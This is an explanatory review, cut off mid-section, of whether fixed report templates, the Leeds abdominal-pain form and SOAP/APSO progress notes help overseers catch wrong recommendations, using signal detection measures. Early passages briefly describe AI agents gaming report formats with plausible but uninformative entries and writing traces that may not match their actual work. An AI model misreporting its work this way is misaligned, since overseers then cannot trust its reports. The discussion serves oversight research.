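# Do Required Report Formats Help People Catch Errors in AI Recommendations?

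## What a required report format is, and how to tell whether it helps

A required report format is a rule that every report must contain the same fields, usually in the same order. For example, a hospital may require every radiology report to give the reason for the scan, the technique, the findings and a conclusion, each under its own heading. A template is the paper or on-screen form that sets out these fields. Most of the long-run evidence on required formats comes from medicine, because doctors and nurses have used them for decades.

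The idea has recently spread to artificial intelligence. An overseer, here, is the person who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's recommendation. Overseers often read a report of the recommendation but never see the work behind it. Some researchers now want AI systems to report in set fields, so that overseers have more to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), for example, proposes that AI agents that write software list the conditions they tested and the checks that remain.

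### One recommendation, written twice

Take an invented case. On 14 October an AI system processes the record of a 78-year-old patient with a urinary infection and recommends nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic. The recommendation is wrong. A blood test on 12 October put the patient's kidney function at 22 on the usual scale, the estimated glomerular filtration rate or eGFR, on which healthy young adults score above 90. Doctors avoid nitrofurantoin at that level, because too little of the drug reaches the urine and too much stays in the body. The system used an older result. In free text, its report might read:

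> Symptoms typical of a lower urinary tract infection. No known allergies; kidney function adequate. Recommend nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for five days.

In a fixed template, the same recommendation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily, five days |
| Reason | Lower urinary tract infection |
| Allergies | None known |
| Kidney function, with date of test | eGFR 61, 3 March |
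| Evidence against the recommendation | None found |
| Checks still to do | None |

An overseer can check the dose and the symptoms in either version. But the free text gives no number or date to support the word "adequate", so to check it the overseer has to think of the kidneys unprompted and open the laboratory results. The template gives both, and a seven-month-old kidney test in a 78-year-old is a good reason to look for a newer one.

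The last two rows are different, because "None found" would look the same whether the system had searched the whole record or none of it. An overseer therefore learns nothing about the patient from that row and has no reason to be reassured by it.

### How formats differ

People use "structured report" for so many kinds of document that two studies of structured reporting may have little in common. Nobel, Kok and Robben (2020) make this complaint about radiology in *Redefining the structure of structured reporting in radiology*. They reserve "standardization" for agreement about a report's content and vocabulary, and "structured reporting" for the software that helps a radiologist write the report. That software may only impose headings in a fixed order, or it may also supply content through drop-down menus, pick lists and fill-in-the-blank sentences.

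The choice of fields clearly matters. The kidney row helps only because the template's designer foresaw that kidneys would matter. If the danger had been an interaction with another drug, the same template would not have helped. The order of the fields may matter too, since a reader who reads the recommendation first may take everything below it as support.

A format can also restrict vocabulary. Coded entries are easy to search and count, as *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* explains, but clinicians turn to free text when no code fits what they have found. Codes can hide as much as loose prose does. If the kidney field were a drop-down menu with the options "adequate" and "reduced", the template would have left out the same information as the free text.

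A template may be blank when a person opens it, or prefilled with a default or an AI's answer. A prefilled answer stands unless someone objects, so the person doesn't have to supply one as they would for a blank field.

Who fills in the report also matters. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes structured reasoning fields for AI agents but acknowledges that the agent fills them in itself. The fields therefore contain the agent's own account of its reasoning, not an independent record of the computation. The same caution applies to a trace, the record shown to a user of the steps an AI agent took. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a trace as a narrative of due diligence, which may not match what the system did.

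Finally, formats differ in who reads the report and whether the reader must do anything. The reader may be a colleague about to act, an auditor a year later, or nobody. Software can make the writer fill in a field by using a "hard stop", a screen that will not advance until the field has an entry. *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* describes a hospital record system that works this way. Most of the template above requires no action from its reader, but a designer could add a similar requirement, such as making the overseer enter the date of the latest kidney test before signing.

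### The path from author to correction

A format can prevent harm only through what people or machines do with it, and this takes five steps. First, the format draws the author's attention to something, as when a field for kidney function prompts the author, human or AI, to look up the result. Second, the author has to record the result. Third, a reader has to search the record and find it. Fourth, the reader must check it against evidence outside the report, in this case the laboratory system. Finally, the overseer has to correct the error by changing or rejecting the recommendation.

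Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the reader's part of this path similarly. Overseers must have access to relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority, the skill and a workable means to intervene. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Providers must enable overseers to interpret a system's output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it.

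The path can break at any step, and three kinds of break recur.

Box-filling is completing a field without doing the check it stands for, so the record no longer shows what the author paid attention to. *CORESS Feedback*, from a confidential reporting scheme for surgeons, describes a patient whose heart stopped four days after a valve replacement. The leads for the pacemaker box and for external pacing were missing from the resuscitation trolley, which staff checked against a list every morning. Someone had ticked the leads as present that day, and nobody had removed them since. AI systems can also fill boxes this way. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* uses the term "format gaming" for entries that sound plausible but are uninformative.

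Copy-forward is carrying text from an earlier record into a new one, with or without review. *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for software that brings a whole earlier note into a new one, and treats the pasting of selected passages separately. In both cases, text can enter the record without anyone rechecking it, so an old error or outdated result may be repeated. Copying also has legitimate uses, since it may preserve a specialist's exact wording better than retyping. In the nitrofurantoin case, the March kidney result was copied forward, and the date beside it gives the overseer a chance to notice that it may be out of date.

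False assurance is a rise in confidence, without a rise in accuracy, because a report looks complete. It does harm after the reader has searched the report and before they check it against the evidence. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) is about the wider phenomenon of safety work that reassures people without good reason. An overseer who sees six filled rows may assume that somebody has already looked. If so, the template has made the kidney result easier to find but given the overseer less reason to verify it.

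When the author is a machine, the reader may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers both missing a problem because the machine did not flag it and following the machine when its advice is wrong. Overreliance, much as *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines it, is accepting a wrong recommendation. If a doctor at the end of a shift sees "None found" and signs the prescription for nitrofurantoin, that is overreliance, probably caused by automation bias. A doctor who opened the laboratory results but misread 22 as 62 would have accepted the same wrong recommendation despite checking.

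People can also err by rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this under-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and they count reliance as appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers can judge a format at several stages, and a good result at one is only weak evidence of a good result at the next. The easiest measure is completeness, the share of required fields that hold an entry, which is 100% for the nitrofurantoin template. Another is how quickly a reader finds a given fact, such as the kidney result. Neither measure depends on whether the entries are correct or on what the reader does with them.

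A format can also make the author more accurate, which is a separate outcome from helping the overseer catch errors. For example, a kidney field may prompt the author to look up the latest test and so avoid writing a wrong recommendation. Counting the errors the overseer catches can then be misleading, because an overseer who receives fewer wrong recommendations has fewer to catch. The fair measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer catches.

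Harm avoided is the outcome that matters most, and Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by it. It is also the hardest outcome to attribute to the format, because even if the doctor misses the error, a pharmacist may stop the nitrofurantoin, or the patient may take it and come to no harm.

Some papers warn against treating one outcome as evidence of another. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) recommends testing AI-assisted reports at several levels, including whether users can detect and correct errors, and rejects any single accuracy score as proof of safety. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* cautions that notes can become more specific to the visit without anyone checking their accuracy.

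It is even harder to tell whether a format helps when it is introduced along with training, observation or feedback. If errors fall after a hospital introduces a new form and a week of teaching, the teaching may have caused the drop.

### More suspicious or more discerning

The detection rate can mislead on its own, because an overseer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but be useless. A test of a format therefore also needs to measure the false alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations that the overseer wrongly rejects. Researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong to measure either rate, so they often use seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately placed in a report.

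Signal detection theory combines the rates. It assumes that each recommendation seems wrong to the overseer to some degree, that incorrect ones seem more wrong on average, and that the overseer rejects any that pass a personal threshold. An overseer can therefore catch more errors either by getting better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones or by lowering the threshold and rejecting more of both. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI hide shifts in the threshold.

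The standard measure of the ability to tell the two apart is d' ("d-prime"):

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, and a rate of 5% gives −1.64 (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). A d' of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and a larger d' means that the overseer distinguishes them better. The criterion c measures the overseer's threshold for rejecting a recommendation. It is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, and a lower c means that the overseer rejects recommendations more readily.

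Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an overseer reviews them once as free text and once in a template.

| | Free text | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught, of 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, of 900 | 45 | 180 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| z(detection rate) | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.64 | −0.84 |
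| d' | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Criterion c | 0.82 | 0.29 |

A study that counted only caught errors would show that the template raised detection from 50% to 60%, but would miss that d' fell by a third. With the template, the overseer is more suspicious but worse at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. The share of rejections that were justified fell from about half with free text (50 of 95) to a quarter with the template (60 of 240).

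The template compares even less well if the free-text overseer becomes stricter. At a d' of 1.64, a free-text overseer who rejected 20% of the correct recommendations would catch about 79 of the 100 errors, compared with 60 under the template. To catch 60, that overseer would need to reject only about 74 correct recommendations, compared with 180 under the template.

Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile. The template in the example leads to 10 more catches and 135 more false alarms, which is a good trade if a missed error does more than 13.5 times the harm of a false rejection, as it might with a dangerous drug. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the general rule to people who check AI-assisted work: the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. But a hospital can ask overseers to be stricter without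 redesigning the report. The case for a format therefore depends on whether it helps people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones more accurately, or just as accurately with less effort.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d' is independent of the threshold only if people's impressions of wrongness follow normal curves with equal spread for right and wrong items. To test whether this holds, researchers need graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than only accept-or-reject decisions.

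d' is also hard to estimate from a small test. An overseer who catches all 10 seeded errors has a detection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of errors, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. It adjusts the false alarms in the same way. This makes d' finite, but with only 10 errors, one more or one fewer catch still changes the raw detection rate by ten percentage points.

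## Structured forms for acute abdominal pain, 1972 to 2006

In the early 1970s a team in Leeds began combining a fixed form with a computer's diagnosis for patients with acute abdominal pain. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, define the condition as previously undiagnosed pain that has lasted a week or less. About half of the patients who reach hospital with it have no serious cause, and about a quarter have appendicitis. Surgeons who operate too readily perform negative laparotomies, opening abdomens that needed no emergency surgery. If they wait too long, the appendix may perforate, or burst. These two outcomes correspond roughly to false alarms and misses.

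A junior doctor usually saw the patient first and filled in the form. The program then suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor could accept or ignore, so the same person wrote the report and oversaw the recommendation. More senior doctors later reviewed the junior doctor's diagnosis. Most hospitals adopted the form, the computer and some feedback on performance as a bundle, but a few studies tried to separate the parts.

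### The Leeds form and program

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon and researcher at the University of Leeds, led the work. According to Hasman's 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team first checked which symptoms and signs different doctors interpreted the same way. They dropped the items on which doctors disagreed and defined the rest precisely. The doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a structured form, and in the early years a research assistant typed the entries into the computer.

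The program compared those entries with records of past patients and gave a probability for each of seven common diagnoses. It used Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating a probability with new evidence. When the team replaced the records with doctors' estimates of how often each sign accompanies each disease, the program performed significantly worse.

An example with invented numbers shows one step of the calculation. Suppose that 30% of past patients had appendicitis and 70% had non-specific pain. The pain had moved to the lower right of the abdomen in 60% of the patients with appendicitis, but in only 15% of the others. For a new patient whose pain has moved in this way:

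P(appendicitis) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.285 ≈ 63%

One answer has raised the probability of appendicitis from 30% to 63%. The program repeats the step for the next finding, starting from 63%. It makes the simplifying assumption that findings are independent of one another among patients with the same disease. If the doctor never asks whether the pain moved, the probability stays at 30%, so the quality of the advice depends on the form.

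The first Leeds trial, in 1971, covered 304 patients. The program's leading diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw the patient. But the doctors did not see the program's output, so the trial did not measure its effect on their judgement.

A larger Leeds series of 552 patients gave the first sign of such an effect. The doctors' own diagnoses improved markedly during the trial, and the share of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figures moved back towards their old levels. A general advance in surgery would not have reversed like this, so something about the trial probably caused the improvement, perhaps the form, the computer or the presence of researchers.

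### Eight hospitals, before and after

Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, tested the system on a much larger scale in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986). They followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight English hospitals. The patients included 4,075 from a baseline period before the system arrived and 12,662 from a test period. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the one at discharge.

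| | Baseline | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| First doctor gave no diagnosis | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Wrong first diagnoses later corrected | 26.9% | 37.0% |
| Inflamed appendices that had perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All these differences except the fall in deaths were too large to attribute to chance. But part of the 20-point gain in the first doctor's accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often, because Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error. Without the patients who received no diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, a gain of 14 points. That figure may slightly understate the system's benefit, since doctors in the baseline period presumably left the hardest cases blank.

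The correction rate is the result that comes closest to measuring oversight. When the first diagnosis was wrong, consultation, further tests and review corrected it in 26.9% of cases at baseline and 37.0% in the test period. This is a strict detection rate, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another did not count. The number of corrections per 100 patients fell from about 15 to 13 because the junior doctors passed on fewer errors.

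Adams and colleagues give no false alarm rate, which here would be the share of correct first diagnoses that reviewers changed to wrong ones. Their other figures allow a rough estimate if they all cover the same patients. At baseline, 45.6 of every 100 first diagnoses were correct and reviewers corrected another 14.6, which would bring the total to 60.2. Only 57.9 were correct after investigation, so reviewers must have changed about 2.3 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, or 5% of those that had been right. The same calculation for the test period gives 6%. Using these estimates, d' rose from about 1.0 to 1.2, which suggests that reviewers became slightly better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, as well as readier to change a diagnosis.

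The form may have helped reviewers by giving them a fuller account of the patient. But they also had new test results and more time to watch the illness develop. Adams and colleagues report the correction rate only for all the hospitals combined, so the effects of the form, the computer and the feedback can't be separated.

Doctors completed the form for 9,751 of the 12,610 patients who should have had one (77.3%). They obtained the computer's output in about three-quarters of the cases where the trial encouraged them to, and in many of those cases a research assistant ran the program for them.

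The program's leading diagnosis was right for 68.2% of the 5,739 patients whose final diagnosis was known. The remaining cases, nearly a third, could have been used to test for overreliance, but Adams and colleagues do not report how often doctors followed the program's wrong diagnoses. They write that the few doctors hostile to the system ignored it and that the others "appear to have used the system responsibly".

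The before-and-after design is the study's main weakness. Patients in the two periods were similar in age, sex and diagnosis, but doctors may work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. Adams and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that staggering the changes at four hospitals corrected for it. Liu and colleagues were unconvinced by the study, objecting that the hospitals had followed different protocols and that the results should not have been pooled, although the trends were similar across hospitals.

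### Separating the form from the computer

At the four hospitals with staggered changes, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into four groups. One group used only the form, another used the form and a computer, another used the form and received feedback on its performance, and the last had all three.

The accuracy of first diagnoses rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% where doctors also had computers. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged 68% or more. The form thus appears to account for 11 points and the computer for another 8, and a statistical model that estimated their separate effects also found them about equal. The estimate for the form is less secure. Doctors with and without computers worked in the same period, but no group worked without the form, so its 11 points rest entirely on a comparison with the past.

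Sutton's 1989 review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, found poor trial design, bias, selective reporting and "statistical naivety" in the research. Sutton still accepted that patients had fared better after hospitals introduced the system, but attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback. Sutton recommended that future work concentrate on those rather than on the computer.

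Sutton's other work gave a reason to doubt the computer's contribution. His *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) describes a test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. Doctors were right 65% of the time, while one program was right between 48% and 59% of the time, depending on the hospital, and an amended version between 56% and 62%. A program less accurate than the doctors seems unlikely to have produced most of the 20-point gain in England, though it could still have helped doctors whose mistakes differed from its own.

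De Dombal's explanation was similar to Sutton's. In *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* (1990), he argued that computer support brought substantial benefits, but attributed them mostly to a "constant stimulus". *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared forms, live computer advice and computer-based teaching among inexperienced doctors at two hospitals, with 12,506 patients in all. Forms with live advice produced better results than forms alone. But forms with the teaching package did at least as well as forms with live advice, so doctors could apparently get the same benefit without a recommendation for each patient.

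Some evidence also counts against the form. At hospitals that had adopted the whole system, the rates of negative laparotomies and perforations moved back towards their old levels when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors still filled in the forms. Another hospital used a structured schedule, without a diagnostic program, to record 3,073 patients. Of the preliminary diagnoses, 54% were correct, compared with 58% for 790 patients in an earlier baseline. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the 11-point gain.

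### A control group from the past

A randomised trial could have settled whether the form itself helped. Liu and colleagues looked for trials that measured how such tools affected patients or doctors' decisions. Of the 15 papers they examined in detail, only one, published by Wellwood and colleagues in 1992, met their criteria. According to the review, Wellwood and colleagues randomly assigned 40 doctors to four groups, and the doctors saw 5,193 patients in total. The table gives the review's figures and the d' values calculated from them.

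| | No form or computer | Form | Form and computer | Form, computer and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,610 | 1,598 | 986 | 999 |
| Admitted to hospital | 42.8% | 38.2% | 38.5% | 34.2% |
| Appendicitis cases recognised by the first doctor | 29 of 102 | 39 of 92 | 35 of 73 | 26 of 57 |
| Other patients wrongly diagnosed with appendicitis | 4.0% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| d' for appendicitis | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
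| Perforated appendices | 21 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Negative laparotomies | 30 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The group without a form in the 1992 trial was almost certainly not a concurrent control group. One of the eight hospitals in the 1986 study was Whipps Cross in London, where Wellwood was a surgeon. During that study's baseline period, Whipps Cross saw 1,611 patients and admitted 689. The 1992 group without a form had 1,610 patients and also 689 admissions. The other three groups in the 1992 trial add up to 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, the same totals as the hospital's test period in the 1986 study.

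If the groups are the same, Wellwood and colleagues can only have randomised doctors among the three groups that used the form, so the comparison between form and no form is another before-and-after comparison. It is also not independent of the 1986 study, because the same patients make up nearly a third of that study. Liu and colleagues had excluded the 1986 study because it was not randomised.

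The comparison among the three form groups is more reliable. Adding the computer to the form made almost no difference to admissions. Doctors with the form alone admitted 38.2% of their patients, and doctors with the form and the computer admitted 38.5%. The group that also attended monthly feedback meetings admitted 34.2%.

With the form alone, first doctors recognised 42% of appendicitis cases, up from 28%, while false alarms hardly changed. This suggests that they became better at distinguishing appendicitis from other conditions, not just more inclined to suspect it. But the numbers are small, and once the analysis allows for differences between individual doctors, the variation in recognition across the four groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

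Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in perforations or negative laparotomies. Perforations occurred in 1.3% of patients without the form and in about 0.7% of patients in the other groups combined. The trial recorded only 46 perforations, so a real halving of the risk could easily fail to reach significance. The result is therefore weak evidence that the form and computer had no effect.

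In their review, Liu and colleagues also estimated that a paper checklist is likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer-based tool, though they acknowledged that the available data could not support a full cost-effectiveness analysis. Much of the estimated difference probably reflects the low price of paper. In the 1986 study, each computer system cost £2,500, plus £500 a year for maintenance, and some hospitals also paid a part-time assistant about £3,000 a year. Liu and colleagues called structured checklists promising and recommended research comparing paper and computer versions directly.

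### Why the form may have helped

The form probably helped because it made doctors collect evidence before reaching a judgement. A junior doctor who suspects appendicitis after two questions may stop asking, but a form with a field for each important symptom and sign prompts the doctor to continue. Hasman suggests doctors did better with the form because they recorded more of the relevant facts. If so, the form worked mainly by making the doctors who filled it in more accurate, and secondarily by helping reviewers find mistakes.

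The sequence of work would have strengthened this effect. The program could not give advice until someone entered the findings, so the doctor had to examine the patient first, whereas a form that an AI system has already filled in presents the advice before the evidence. Many doctors in the 1992 trial also diagnosed without the computer's help, since in the groups that had a computer, its output was available before the doctor's diagnosis in only 39% of eligible cases.

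Liu and colleagues give a simpler reason in their notes on that trial, attributing the major benefit to forms that required doctors to record a diagnosis. A doctor who has to name a disease must at least weigh the alternatives, and a senior colleague then has a definite claim to check. But a required diagnosis can be a guess, so accuracy among the patients who received one matters more than the drop in diagnoses left blank.

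The main alternative explanation for the gains is motivation. Adams and colleagues believed that the whole package had created a climate in which inexperienced doctors wanted to do the work correctly. Gains from better evidence should last as long as doctors fill in the form properly, whereas gains from motivation should fade once the computer and the researchers have gone, even where the form remains in use. Perforations and negative laparotomies returned at hospitals that kept the form, which fits motivation better, at least for surgical outcomes.

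Most hospitals did not use the system for long. Hasman reported that the desktop version took about five minutes per patient, which was too long for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients a day. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) studied seven health districts in north-west England that introduced the system on trial in 1987. After 12 months, only two still used it in routine care.

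## The clinical progress note: section order, copied text and automatic text

The Leeds form covered one complaint, so its designers could list every finding a doctor should collect. A doctor or nurse writes a progress note at each visit or on each day of a hospital stay, whatever the complaint. The note's format usually fixes only the sections and their order, and the writer decides what goes into them.

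### Weed's problem-oriented record

The American physician Lawrence Weed devised the order that most progress notes follow. *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, a history of the medical record in teaching, traces the idea to the 1950s, when Weed taught at Yale and worried that trainee doctors collected and recorded information haphazardly. It quotes his aim of making the student go "through the labor of organizing his thoughts". Weed (1968) presented his remedy, the problem-oriented medical record, in *Medical records that guide and teach*.

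Hospital records of the time grouped entries by source, with nurses' notes in one place and laboratory reports in another. *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care* (Froom, 1977) describes Weed's system, which organizes the record by problem instead. The doctor collects a defined set of background information, lists and numbers the patient's problems, makes a plan for each one, and then writes progress notes under the same numbers. Suspected diagnoses may not go on the list. A doctor who suspects a duodenal ulcer must write "abdominal pain" until an endoscopy shows the ulcer. This rule helps keep anyone who checks the record later from mistaking a guess for an established diagnosis.

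Each progress note has four sections, known by their initials as SOAP. "Subjective" is what the patient reports, "objective" is what the examination and tests show, "assessment" is the author's interpretation, and "plan" is what happens next. Weed wanted a separate set of these for each problem, as *Problem-oriented documentation* explains. An invented note on a patient's second problem, a cough, might read:

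| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Dry cough for six weeks. No cold or fever beforehand. Started ramipril for high blood pressure two months ago. |
| Objective | Temperature 36.7 °C. Oxygen saturation 98%. Lungs clear. |
| Assessment | Cough following a viral infection. |
| Plan | Reassure. Review in four weeks. |

The assessment is probably wrong. A dry cough is a common side effect of ramipril, and the patient describes no infection. A reader can work this out from the note alone, because the author recorded the evidence separately from the conclusion. But the format doesn't require the author to connect the two.

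American medical schools quickly adopted the system. According to Froom, 82% of them were teaching it by 1972, and the Veterans Administration required it in its hospitals. Froom called this acceptance extraordinary, because only two studies had compared the new records with the old and neither had found an advantage. One examined anaemia care at a single hospital before the change and four months after it. Critics replied that the hospital had not yet implemented the full system. The other timed readers answering ten factual questions from each kind of record and found no difference in speed or accuracy.

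Sceptics suspected that any benefits were due to the enthusiasm and closer supervision that came with the new records, which is also the main doubt about the Leeds results. Some also objected that the system took each problem out of the context of the whole patient. For example, ramipril belongs to problem 1, high blood pressure, so an author who kept the problems strictly apart might never mention it under problem 2, the cough.

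### Putting the conclusion first

The assessment and plan come last in a progress note, so reaching them in a long note on a screen takes a lot of scrolling. Some hospitals have therefore moved them to the top, an order known as APSO. Lin, a physician at the University of Colorado, led an early trial at 13 clinics in 2010. According to Healthcare IT News' *Physicians rethinking the progress note*, eight of the clinics required the new order and the other five left it optional. Within two months, every clinician at the clinics that required it had adopted it, as had slightly more than half of those at the other five.

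Colorado's hospitals and clinics later made APSO their standard template. *Successful Implementation of APSO Notes Across a Major Health System* (Sieja and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 survey of their clinicians. About 71% of respondents said APSO made relevant data easier to find, 68% said it made clinical reasoning easier to follow, and 80% were satisfied with it when reading notes. But only 564 of 3,170 clinicians replied, and those with no strong view may have ignored the email. The high rate of use is also hard to interpret, because anyone who preferred SOAP had to build or choose another template.

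Doctors' impressions of speed can also be wrong. Doctors in Lin's trial reported that APSO notes were faster to use, but the measured times showed no detectable difference.

Belden, Koopman and colleagues, in *Dynamic Electronic Health Record Note Prototype* (2017), tested section order more closely. They asked 16 primary care physicians to imagine they were about to see a colleague's patient for the first time. Each physician read four notes in random order, each in a different style. The first was an ordinary SOAP note. The second used APSO, which puts the assessment and plan on top, and moved background history into a second column. The third and fourth also used APSO but folded long sections under headers that listed the abnormal findings. The third had one column and the fourth had two.

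The physicians had 15 to 30 seconds for each task. They had to find the diagnoses and orders from the last visit, then the abnormal entries in the review of systems (a check for symptoms in each part of the body), the physical examination and the test results. The researchers interrupted the first task with a question about another patient, as might happen in a clinic.

| | SOAP | APSO, two columns | APSO, folding | APSO, folding, two columns |
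|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and orders, median seconds | 26.2 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 24.8 |
| Review of systems, median seconds | 20.0 | 18.7 | 13.4 | 12.9 |
| Physical examination, median seconds | 23.0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Test results, median seconds | 13.3 | 13.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| Requested items found | 68.8% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 58.5 | 74.8 | 81.8 | 77.5 |

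Moving the assessment and plan to the top did not make anything in them significantly faster to find. The folding headers produced the large gains in speed, cutting the time to find physical examination information almost in half. Physicians also rated the SOAP note the least usable.

Physicians seem to have been more accurate with the APSO notes, but it is doubtful that section order was the reason. The percentages for individual physicians are possible only if the SOAP note contained 17 items to find and the two-column APSO note contained 15. The two notes must therefore have described different invented patients. On average, physicians found about 11.7 items in the SOAP note and 11.9 in the two-column APSO note. With the same time limits and fewer items to find, they would have scored a higher percentage on the APSO note even if section order made no difference.

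Hultman and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes*, avoided this problem by rotating the orders across the same four patients. They gave 23 trainee doctors nine notes on each patient and asked for a spoken summary. The trainees read APSO notes a minute faster per patient than SOAP notes, although they rated SOAP as slightly less work. They were slowest when the order varied from note to note, which added another 0.9 minutes. Scrolling took up about 39% of their reading time regardless of the order. These are average differences in a small group, and the study did not test them for statistical significance, but they suggest that readers benefit from both a predictable order and an early conclusion.

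### Finding a fact and catching a wrong conclusion

The usual argument for APSO is that readers skip to the assessment anyway. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) found support for this when they tracked hospital doctors' eyes in *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?* The doctors read medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even where these were longer than the assessment and plan. In the spoken handoffs they then gave, only 9% of the content came from outside the assessment and plan. In the cough example, a doctor who read this way could easily miss ramipril in a medication list.

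Reading habits vary, however. When Hultman and colleagues asked 22 trainees how they read a single note, 14 said they began with the subjective section and six with the assessment and plan. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* found that ophthalmologists and their staff did very little manual review of notes.

Jennifer Middleton, a family physician who supervises trainees, objected to APSO in a post on KevinMD (2018). Middleton has to read the evidence in trainees' notes and found it jarring to read the conclusion first. Middleton also warned that the new order discourages people from reading the patient's story. A colleague taking over a patient may mainly need to know the plan, but a supervisor has to decide whether it is right, as does someone overseeing an AI's recommendations.

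Neither experiment can show which order better helps an overseer catch a wrong conclusion. In the experiment by Belden and colleagues, a physician could have found "cough following a viral infection" in two seconds and scored full marks without considering whether that diagnosis was right. Hultman and colleagues timed the reading and the summaries but did not place wrong assessments in the notes.

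An overseer who reads "viral infection" first may treat the clear lungs as confirmation and pass over the ramipril, whereas one who reads the evidence first can form an independent opinion. But an overseer who already knows the conclusion may have a better idea of what to look for, such as a recent cold. A fair test would give overseers the same right and wrong assessments in both orders and measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

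Belden and colleagues accidentally included one error. In the fourth style, the header's summary of the physical examination disagreed with the full text folded beneath it. Physicians did worse on that section than on the same section in the other notes, and those who noticed the discrepancy lost trust in the display. The researchers do not report how many of the 16 physicians noticed. The episode still points to a risk of time-saving summaries, because a reader who relies on the header has no reason to open the full text and find the contradiction.

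Sieja and colleagues mention a hypothesis that APSO also allows more automatically inserted data, because readers no longer have to get through the data to reach the assessment. If so, the evidence sections could grow longer and less useful, and readers might be less likely to notice.

### Payment for filled fields

American payment rules gave doctors a reason to fill those sections. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, tied payment to documentation. An insurer cannot watch the consultation, so it relies on the note as evidence of the work. The rules called for particular numbers of examination findings and items in the review of systems. A doctor who asked about and recorded only the relevant symptoms could therefore have less documentation to support payment than one who filled every field.

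A physician who learned SOAP in 1973 recalled on KevinMD (2017) that doctors then wrote about the patient's problems and felt no need for a complete review of systems and physical examination every day. The physician called the notes of 2017 "unreadable computer printout".

Electronic templates made the extra fields quick to fill. One click can insert the findings of a normal examination, and the phrase "all other systems negative" covers every symptom the author has not mentioned. Examining a patient still takes minutes, so the rules rewarded filling in boxes wherever nobody checked the entries. Templates, imported results, copied passages and now AI drafting systems also add text that the author never typed.

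*Problem-oriented documentation* reports that Medicare's January 2021 guideline changes reduced the need for a set number of findings and put more weight on the complexity of the patient's problems. The largest studies below of inaccurate and duplicated notes use records from before the changes, so they cannot show whether the changes helped.

### Notes compared with observed visits

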